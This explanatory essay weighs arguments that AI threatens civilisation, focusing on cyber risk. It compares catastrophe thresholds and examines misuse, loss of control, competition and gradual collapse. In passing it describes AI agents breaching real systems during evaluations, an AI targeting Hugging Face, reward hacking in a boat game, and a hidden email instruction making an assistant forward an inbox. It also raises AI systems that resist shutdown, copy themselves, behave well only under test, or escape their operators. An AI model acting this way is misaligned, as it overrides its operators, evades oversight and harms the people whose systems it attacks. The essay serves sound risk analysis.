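# AI as a global risk to civilisation, and where cyber risk fits in the argument

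## What counts as a global risk and what counts as a cyber risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which used to require human intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. Since 2023 many researchers, officials and heads of AI companies have argued that it puts human civilisation at risk. In 2026 their most concrete examples came from computer security, where AI systems had begun to find serious flaws in widely used software and some had broken into real networks during tests.

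People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that AI makes cyberattacks worse, that such attacks could cause a catastrophe, and that the catastrophe could threaten civilisation. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the next. A rise in break-ins, for instance, does not show how many people a break-in could kill. Writers on AI also use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. One law uses it for losses above $1 billion, while a standard academic text clearly applies it only at $10 trillion, ten thousand times as much.

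### Extinction, collapse and recovery

In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely used definition of existential risk. It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" (quoted in Kasirzadeh, 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 definition focuses on humanity, covering its extinction or a decline in its potential from which it cannot recover. Both definitions include cases in which people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove. In plainer terms, and for a discussion of civilisation, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

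A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm across much of the world, whether or not humanity recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly 10% of the world's population and still allow recovery. Survivors rebuilt after both of its historical examples, the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

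There are two reasons to give recovery so much weight. The first comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because the surviving 1% could have had descendants for a very long time. Grey and Segerie add a practical reason: a society can learn from a catastrophe it survives and improve its defences, but it has to prevent an existential one. They also note that, according to earlier research, a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely improbable. The chance of recovery matters a good deal for cyber risk, since an attack on computers leaves most people, farmland and books intact.

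Ord treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh disputes this, and proposes that smaller AI-induced disruptions could wear down society's resilience over a long period until a further shock triggers an unrecoverable collapse. If she is right, a hundred moderate cyberattacks could together weaken society enough for such a collapse, even if none of them would alone. Her hypothesis is hard to test, because almost any present harm might be a step towards collapse and she leaves the question of where the critical threshold lies to other work.

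Usage varies even among specialists. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger use "global catastrophic" only for human extinction or the end of civilisation, a far higher threshold than Grey and Segerie's.

### Where five definitions draw the line

Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković gave the best-known numbers for what counts as a global catastrophic risk in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They named one loss that is clearly too small to count and one that is clearly large enough, and accepted that the term is vague in between.

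Three newer thresholds come from work on AI itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a severity scale in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for deciding which abilities of the company's models call for special safeguards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets a threshold for legal duties. One of those duties is to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models (Mayer Brown, 2025).

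The last three columns of the table apply each definition to an imaginary cyberattack that kills and injures nobody and costs the sum shown.

| Definition and date | Wording | $10 billion | $200 billion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: Bostrom (2013), Ord (2020) | Extinction, or, in Kasirzadeh's summary of Ord, "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive" | No | No | No, unless collapse follows |
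| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Counts: "10 million fatalities or 10 trillion dollars worth of economic loss". Does not count: 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | No | Unclear | Yes |
| "Catastrophic": Saeri and colleagues (June 2026) | "more than 1 million human deaths", "more than USD $100B damage", or civilisation-scale intangible harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Severe harm": OpenAI (version 2, 15 April 2025) | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or else "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | No | Yes, just | Yes |
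| "Catastrophic risk": SB 53, California Legislature (approved 29 September 2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or "more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property", in a single incident | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions |

Bostrom and Ćirković give $10 billion, the size of this attack, as too small to count as a global catastrophe. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the attack is at the top of the "severe" band, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. Their summary of the scale gives no label for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The attack is still ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

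That "yes" holds only if the loss comes from one incident and an advanced AI model has done one of the things on a short list in the statute. For cyberattacks, the model must have acted with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step with a chatbot's help would probably fall outside that item on the list. The law also refers to damage to property or loss of it, but much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost sales, and it isn't obvious how a court would count those.

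A $200 billion loss from the attack would be twice the Delphi study's threshold and would only just fit OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". Bostrom and Ćirković's definition doesn't settle whether a loss of that size counts. A $10 trillion loss, a little under a tenth of annual world output, would meet every numerical definition, although American prices have risen by about half since 2008 and a strict reader might raise Bostrom and Ćirković's figure to match. Even that loss would not be existential. It would resemble a very deep depression, and anyone who calls it an existential risk has to describe the further steps, such as famine or war, that would make recovery impossible.

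The ratio of the monetary threshold to the death threshold varies widely among these definitions. It is about $100,000 per death in the Delphi study, $1 million in Bostrom and Ćirković, $20 million in SB 53 (which counts serious injuries alongside deaths) and something like $100 million in OpenAI's framework, if "thousands" means two thousand and "hundreds of billions" means two hundred billion. These ratios are not proposed as prices for a life. Cyberattacks mostly cause financial losses, so the monetary threshold usually decides whether they qualify. An attack that cost $101 billion and hurt nobody would be "catastrophic" in the Delphi study, as would a plague that killed a million people.

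Two of the thresholds have changed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 referred to harm to "many individuals" and expressly included existential risk, while the current version refers to thousands. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still rating models under the existing framework in November, so the 2025 wording is the latest published definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators halved it before the bill became law on 29 September 2025.

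### The vocabulary of cyber risk

Cyber risk is the chance of harm from the failure of computers and networks, or from attacks on them. The failure can be accidental, as when a faulty update freezes a supermarket's tills and the shop loses a day's sales.

Most attacks begin with a vulnerability, a flaw in a system. For example, a home router might accept an empty password. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, such as a short program that logs in to every router of that model. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate jobs, and companies report them separately. When OpenAI released a specialised security model in November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* gave the company's own figures of 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core,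 of the Linux operating system, 588 of which were previously unknown. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the software's makers do not yet know about it, because the makers have had no days to repair it.

A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine by itself. One infected laptop in an office can pass it to all the others overnight without anyone opening a file. A botnet is a network of compromised machines under one controller. For example, the controller could make ten thousand hacked doorbell cameras request the same web page at once until the site goes down.

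The damage grows when computers control something that people cannot do without. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers a society, such as power, water, hospitals, payments and communications. Some of this infrastructure runs on industrial control systems, which are computers that operate physical equipment, such as the controller that starts a water pump. An attacker who gains access to one can cause physical damage that restoring a backup will not undo.

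Separate systems can also fail together because they share the same software, supplier or flaw. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. For example, two clinics that keep their records with the same online provider both lose access to them when the provider goes down, however well each clinic secures its own building. Common-mode failure matters to whether cyber harm can become global because it lets one flaw affect many places at once.

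The offence–defence balance describes how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. A tool that finds software vulnerabilities can help both sides, and the balance depends on who finds them first. Researchers measure the attacking side in a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks don't harm real systems.

### Three ways in which AI enters an attack

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of AI. A familiar case is a fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing emails that appear to come from a victim's bank. Misuse should be judged by its uplift, which is how much AI adds to what the attacker could do without it. OpenAI includes such a comparison in its framework, which tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.

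People can also attack AI systems themselves, and Grey and Segerie list these attacks separately from cyberattacks that use AI. For example, someone might hide an instruction in an email so that an AI assistant that reads it forwards the whole inbox to a stranger. The danger grows as companies let these systems handle more of their work.

Finally, an AI agent can start an attack that nobody asked for. An agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks with many steps, such as comparing flights and booking one. In July 2026, an OpenAI model targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, then found that its own models had breached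 real systems during evaluations. Such an incident becomes a loss of control when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot readily stop them.

These cases overlap. A criminal who hijacks a company's AI agent and uses it against the company's customers has both attacked an AI system and used AI to attack. The overlap also affects statistics. Saeri and colleagues place deliberate use of AI as a weapon in one category and dangerous abilities, which could do harm through misuse or by accident, in another. The first category also combines cyberattacks with biological and other weapons, so its scores don't measure cyber risk alone.

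### Two readings of "AI has become a global risk"

"AI has become a global risk" can mean either that AI now poses a danger of global harm or that it is already causing such harm. A house with faulty wiring can be at risk of fire for years before anything burns, so the absence of a fire does not show that the wiring is sound.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first time a model had been placed there. By OpenAI's account, Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating is the company's judgement of what its own product is able to do, and does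 not mean that "severe harm" has occurred.

The claim about present harm needs a different sort of evidence, namely records of damage. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, and Saeri and colleagues point to privacy violations and deepfake fraud (deception with AI-made voices or images) that hurt people daily. These harms occur all over the world, but each one is personal or local. To call their sum a global catastrophe, one would have to show that it crosses a stated threshold. Kasirzadeh's theory gives a reason to add up the harms in this way, but SB 53 rules it out by requiring that the harm come from a single incident.

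On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism for extinction, and did not mention cyberattacks.

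By September 2026 the dispute was about what to do, and the summer's break-ins were concrete cases to argue over. Amodei urged the industry to control its pace, and Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Altman made the same promise on 12 September, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. President Trump rejected new guardrails, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, on terms that thezvi considers weaker than Altman's promise.

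At the end of that month Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they argue that even a system built to follow human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

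## The main arguments that AI is a global risk

The 2023 statement on extinction did not include a mechanism, but researchers have proposed several. The arguments are that people could use AI to do harm, that AI systems could escape their makers' control, that rivals could neglect safety to keep up with each other, and that small harms could accumulate until a society collapses. A person can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

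*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers misuse, loss of control and competition, and adds a category of organisational risk. This category includes both accidents, like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the theft of a powerful model from a careless company. Organisational failures mostly add to the other dangers, since criminals can misuse a stolen model and a careless laboratory can release a system it does not control. The argument from accumulated harms is not one of the paper's categories and comes from later work.

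### Misuse

The argument from misuse has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. Most of them lack the skill, money or helpers to do it.
3. AI will give many more people the missing skill, and cheaply.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to compensate.
5. So, sooner or later, someone will cause harm on a global scale.

Such people almost certainly exist. In March 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the cult hoped to bring about the end of the world. In 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned the model into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". It gathered material on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead or hack computers.

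Their main example for the claim that AI will supply the missing skill is biology. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. If, for illustration, each of these people had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 3% a year. If AI raised their number to 300,000, it would be about 26%. This calculation assumes that the newcomers would be no different from today's experts. The newcomers might be more reckless, because they have no career in science to lose, or they might fail at laboratory steps that a chatbot can't do for them.

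The premise about defence is the weakest, at least for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker has the advantage in biology, because a contagious disease can spread worldwide before anyone mounts a defence. They point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection. For cyberattacks, they call it unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, and there is no equivalent for human immune systems.

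People often reply that a defender must block every method of attack while an attacker needs only one that works. Business Today, summarising an analysis by MIT Technology Review, makes this point about biological weapons. It is also true of breaking into a computer. But to cause mass harm, an attacker who has broken in must still spread to other systems or reach something that people cannot live without, and each further step gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

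Governments can misuse AI too. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that surveillance, persuasive AI and autonomous weapons could let a small group keep power permanently. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but an AI system that ran the government would have no natural lifespan. Such a regime would count as an existential catastrophe. They acknowledge that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted groups and monitoring everyone else would make terrorism harder but permanent tyranny easier.

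### Loss of control

The second argument doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Developers usually train an AI system to score well on something they can measure, and the score is only a stand-in for what they want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored more points than it would have by racing.

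A faulty system is more worrying if it also makes long-range plans, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any plan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. A related idea, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so we can't assume that a more intelligent system will be kinder.

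*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) turns this worry into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or hacking. It also makes and carries out plans, and has a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve.

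1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
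6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI with ordinary industrial disasters such as nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it, perhaps by copying itself or by behaving well until resistance was no longer risky.

The weakest step in the argument is from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment. Hendrycks and colleagues leave this step out of their shorter, three-premise version. They go from "some of these systems will seek power" to the conclusion that humanity could lose it, without a premise that the systems would succeed. Carlsmith does discuss the step, and he expects people to fight back. A system that stole money or seized infrastructure would probably provoke recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans. He thinks these corrections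 could fail if AI abilities grew too quickly, if safe systems could not compete with unsafe ones, or if the failures stayed hidden. These fears are reasonable, but they mostly concern conditions that nobody has yet observed.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming that all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these six probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true. The last two columns of the table repeat his calculation with each premise's probability raised by ten percentage points, except the final one, which is capped at 100%.

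| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Running product | Raised figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Much harder to make them safe than merely attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 50% | 33.8% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 75% | 25.3% |
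| Damage grows into permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 50% | 12.7% |
| Disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 12.7% |

His figures give about 5%, the raised figures give almost 13%, and lowering every figure by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could defend a judgement of this kind to within ten points, yet that much uncertainty in each premise makes the highest answer nearly eight times the lowest.

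When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, his estimate of the risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than as a forecast.

The fourth row implies a chance of about 13.5% that misaligned AI causes more than $1 trillion of damage by this route. Of the thresholds in the previous section, that much damage would pass those in the Delphi study and OpenAI's framework, but fall short of Bostrom and Ćirković's upper figure. On Carlsmith's figures, most futures in which AI does this much damage do not end in existential catastrophe.

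Critics have a more basic complaint, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". If you split any prediction into enough steps and give each a modest-sounding probability, the product becomes tiny. Ten steps at 90% give 35%, and twenty give 12%. People are reluctant to write down 99% even where it is right, so every extra step tends to push the answer down. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true when they estimate a later one. Someone who pictured a world in which unsafe systems were easy to build and tempting to use might put the chance of a trillion-dollar failure well above 65%. The catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if somebody with no strong incentive built a dangerous system out of curiosity.

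Carlsmith accepts that, for this last reason, his product is a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two. On the rest, he replies that a single overall guess is also flawed, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He did not give this check much weight, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, filled in the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. This is some evidence that the estimate was not peculiar to Carlsmith, but because Shah used the same premises, it cannot show that they were well chosen.

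The argument could also be reversed. Humanity might keep control only if several things all go right: developers solve the technical problem, careless developers adopt the solution, and governments respond in time to early failures. Multiplying those probabilities tends to give a low chance of survival, for the same arithmetical reason that Carlsmith got a low chance of disaster. Each framing biases the result, so I would not trust a number from one without also seeing the number from the other.

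### Competition

The argument from competition explains why people who understand the dangers might build such systems anyway:

1. Whoever has the most capable AI gains a large commercial or military advantage.
2. Safety work costs time, money or performance.
3. Cautious developers therefore lose ground, and many will cut corners or hand decisions to AI sooner than they would like.
4. No law, agreement or public pressure will stop this.
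5. So somebody will deploy a system that causes a catastrophe.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the early premises with industrial history. Ford rushed the Pinto through design in 25 months to compete with imported cars, and put the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing, competing with Airbus, rushed an updated airliner to market, and two crashes killed 346 people. When Microsoft launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive announced that "a race starts today", and within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users. These cases are good evidence that competition leads to deaths, but much weaker evidence of global catastrophe, since the harm stayed local and, in Ford's case, a jury held the company liable.

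The military version has higher stakes. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who believe that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war, while pressing on means a 10% chance of human extinction. Leaving aside the chance of losing anyway, pressing on is the better choice only if extinction is less than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 divided by 0.10). Parfit would have put the ratio far higher, but leaders who regard defeat as the end of everything they care about might not.

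The hardest part of the argument to establish is that nothing will stop the race. Carlsmith, who is himself pessimistic about international cooperation, lists several technologies that people have limited. Accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted from the vantage point of 1950, and societies have avoided human cloning. In September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, which would also be unexpected in a pure race, although a promise is a smaller concession than a delay.

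Competition mainly raises the probabilities in the other arguments, such as Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion-dollar failure, because it gives companies and armies a reason to use systems they do not fully trust. It does not by itself explain how anyone would die.

### Accumulation without superintelligence

In the usual picture of AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event. Her own "accumulative" hypothesis is that ordinary AI systems could cause a catastrophe through gradual erosion. Carlsmith's argument doesn't fit neatly into either type, because it depends on very capable AI but adds up the damage from many systems and does not assume a sudden takeover.

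The accumulative argument has this form:

1. AI causes many separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs.
2. These harms make each other worse and weaken society's ability to respond.
3. Eventually a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.
4. Society never recovers.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this argument with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals have assembled botnets from household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust official information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In her account, the attack triggers the collapse but does so much damage only because these problems had built up over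 the preceding decades.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops the middle of the argument more fully. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that nobody builds an AI agent with insatiable goals. This removes most of what sceptics dislike about stories of superintelligence. He then argues that the combined harm could be much greater than the sum of the separate harms. Suppose that a cyberattack on hospitals would cost 100 lives by itself and that false rumours about a vaccine would cost another 100. If the same exhausted officials have to handle both in one week, the total might be 500. (The numbers are invented.)

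Bales gives four reasons to expect this. Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in Britain. Wealthy people can buy protection from many of the harms, so they have less reason to fix them. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. He acknowledges that the effect could sometimes be the opposite, for example if a dramatic accident led to regulation that prevented later ones. He sets those cases aside because he wants to show only that the bad outcome is plausible enough to study.

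The claim that society would never recover is harder to support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. That connection is a good reason to expect a shock to spread, but little reason to expect permanent damage, and the world economy did recover from the pandemic. Her scenario ends in wars, which might do permanent damage, but then the argument depends on how destructive those wars would be.

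Bales's own endings avoid part of this difficulty, because they are conditions that could sustain themselves. In one, AI concentrates wealth and military power in so few hands that nobody can take them back. In another, society becomes so weak that an AI takeover succeeds where it would otherwise have failed. In the third, people hand over more and more decisions to AI, without a coup or a collapse.

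*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) is mainly about that slow handover. A company that lets AI negotiate its contracts works faster than one that waits for human staff, so its competitors follow, and governments face similar pressure. The paper cites an earlier scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated industries eventually form an economy that can run without people, and humanity dies out. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and the economy might grow throughout. Bales adds that the AI systems might pursue measurable targets such as national output at the expense of human wellbeing. Any group that went back to human decision-making would fall behind, so people would struggle to reverse course even after they noticed the problem.

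*Why do we need social singularity?* is a critique of both kinds of gradual scenario.

The August 2026 critique points out that Kasirzadeh assumes, as do Kulveit and colleagues, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human society declines. This is a particular problem for Kasirzadeh's argument, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, reliable electricity and investors, which a society close to collapse would struggle to provide. It is less of a problem for a slow handover, in which the economy keeps working but people lose their place in it.

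### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known general case against treating AI as a looming catastrophe. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world and were still "normal" in their sense, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species. Their thesis is a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a recommendation for how people should deal with it.

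Much of the case depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. In slides about the paper, Narayanan distinguishes inventions, such as language models, from the products people build with them, such as AI code editors, and from the slower process of individuals and organisations adopting those products and adapting to them. He argues that the gap between invention and product is big, and that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful. If the later stages take decades, a high test score means little for the wider world, and society has time to correct its mistakes. Carlsmith's premise that damage will grow into disempowerment is less plausible if the growth is slow.

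The sceptics also have a practical argument, which the blogger oliviahelens summarises in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Kasirzadeh thinks AI is wearing away resilience, so on this point the sceptics and the accumulative argument recommend much the same thing, although they disagree about how bad the outcome could be.

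oliviahelens grants that the two authors are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. Her objection is to the inference. The effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but *AI is not normal technology* calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that the technology is normal. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points to another limit: the argument does not extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

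Cyberattacks are another problem for the argument from slow adoption. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system for its records, but an AI-assisted attack can harm it even if it uses no AI. Anthropic's models breached real systems during the company's own evaluations, before any customer was involved. Slow adoption does limit how much of society AI controls, so it remains a good reply to the slow-handover scenario, but it is a much weaker reply to misuse.

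Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is blunter. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, he says that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water" and calls them "sci-fi". An admission in the same report helps his case. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" for how AI would end humanity.

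When asked for specifics, people who believe AI is a global risk usually reply that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without predicting a single move. The analogy assumes that AI will be much more capable than its human opponents and that the real contest is one it can win, both of which are disputed. It also doesn't support the misuse argument, where the attackers are human and it is reasonable to ask how they would carry out the attack.

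Guerrero-Saade also thinks that such stories tempt the leading laboratories because they help with recruiting, and the Los Angeles Times reports a wider suspicion that companies use worst-case scenarios to make their work seem important. According to Business Today, the MIT Technology Review analysis accepts that companies have an incentive to present AI as world-changing, but argues that warning of catastrophe from one's own product is not an obvious marketing strategy. This argument is more convincing about customers than about recruits, because an ambitious engineer might well want to work on the most dangerous technology in the world, particularly for a company that promises to handle it responsibly.

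A better reply is that the arguments are older than the companies. Kasirzadeh traces the idea of machines dominating people to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, and later to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, none of whom had a commercial interest in AI. Motives also cannot make an argument false. They are a good reason to want independent confirmation when a company reports what its own product can do, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra "Critical".

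Carlsmith also expected his social and professional surroundings to distort his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with existential risk, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were worried about it too. He also felt that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, including in unforeseen ways. Both doubts are reasons to take his 5% less literally, though neither refutes a particular premise.

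### Present evidence and future systems

According to Business Today, one contributor to the MIT Technology Review analysis sees no realistic way for AI with present-day abilities to kill everyone, while another notes that some developments once dismissed as speculation have become more plausible. Both could be right, since the first is talking about today's systems and the second about where they are heading. The premises of the four arguments also divide into those about current systems and those about future ones.

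Evidence about present systems is most directly relevant to misuse. Researchers can measure how much a model helps an attacker and whether defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them. They can also observe whether companies shorten safety tests under pressure and whether AI-related harms worsen each other. They can partly observe whether Carlsmith's premises about feasibility and incentives hold. Astra's reported ability to find and exploit unknown flaws is relevant to his "advanced capability" condition, which includes hacking, but hacking ability alone does not make a system APS.

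Researchers can only partly test how hard it would be to make such systems safe. They can study unintended behaviour in today's models, but a more capable system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and examines the evidence for only some of them.

Other premises are about future events that nobody can observe yet. They include the claims that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, that every attempt to restrain a race would fail, and that no one would recover from a collapse. Past collapses and arms agreements are useful comparisons, but none of them involved AI systems more capable than people.

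Suppose progress since 2021 had made it certain that APS systems are feasible and that the incentives to build them are strong, which are Carlsmith's first two premises. With his other figures unchanged, the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from about 5% to just under 10%. If APS systems arrived earlier, there would also be more years before 2070 for things to go wrong, so his later figures might have to rise too. The size of that increase would depend on how difficult alignment is and how people respond to the first serious failures, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure.

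## How cyber harm could grow to the scale of civilisation

A cyberattack could play four roles in a global disaster. It could be the disaster itself, if it stopped power, water and payments across much of the world for months. An AI system that had escaped its operators could use attacks to take over computers and run on them, which would make it hard to remove. An attack could trigger a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, or allow thieves to steal a dangerous AI model. Frequent attacks could also add to the other strains on a society, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

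These roles require very different amounts of cyber damage. Attackers would have to cut off water or power to hundreds of millions of people to cause a collapse directly, but they might only have to blank the screens of one early-warning centre during a crisis to trigger a nuclear war. The risk of triggering a war is therefore a reason for concern even if cyber attacks could never cause a collapse directly.

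### When an outage becomes a collapse

Cities lose power fairly often, and usually few people die. Unaffected regions send help, engineers repair the fault within days, and staff keep some services going by hand in the meantime. There is also usually no attacker who might strike again during repairs. To cause a collapse, attackers would have to overcome all of these protections by hitting many targets at once, doing damage that is slow to repair and can't be worked around by hand, and striking again during the recovery.

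A hypothetical example shows how much each condition matters. Suppose a country has 100 million people in twenty regions of equal population, and an attack stops the water supply in all of them. Repairs take 60 days. The attackers return twice, each time just as the engineers finish, so the water stays off for 180 days. A rough measure of the harm is the number of people affected, multiplied by the length of the outage in days and the share of the normal supply lost.

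| Case | People cut off | Days | Share of supply missing | Person-days without water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 100 million | 180 | 100% | 18 billion |
| Attackers hit only one region | 5 million | 180 | 100% | 900 million |
| Each repair takes 3 days | 100 million | 9 | 100% | 900 million |
| Staff restore 70% of the supply by hand | 100 million | 180 | 30% | 5.4 billion |
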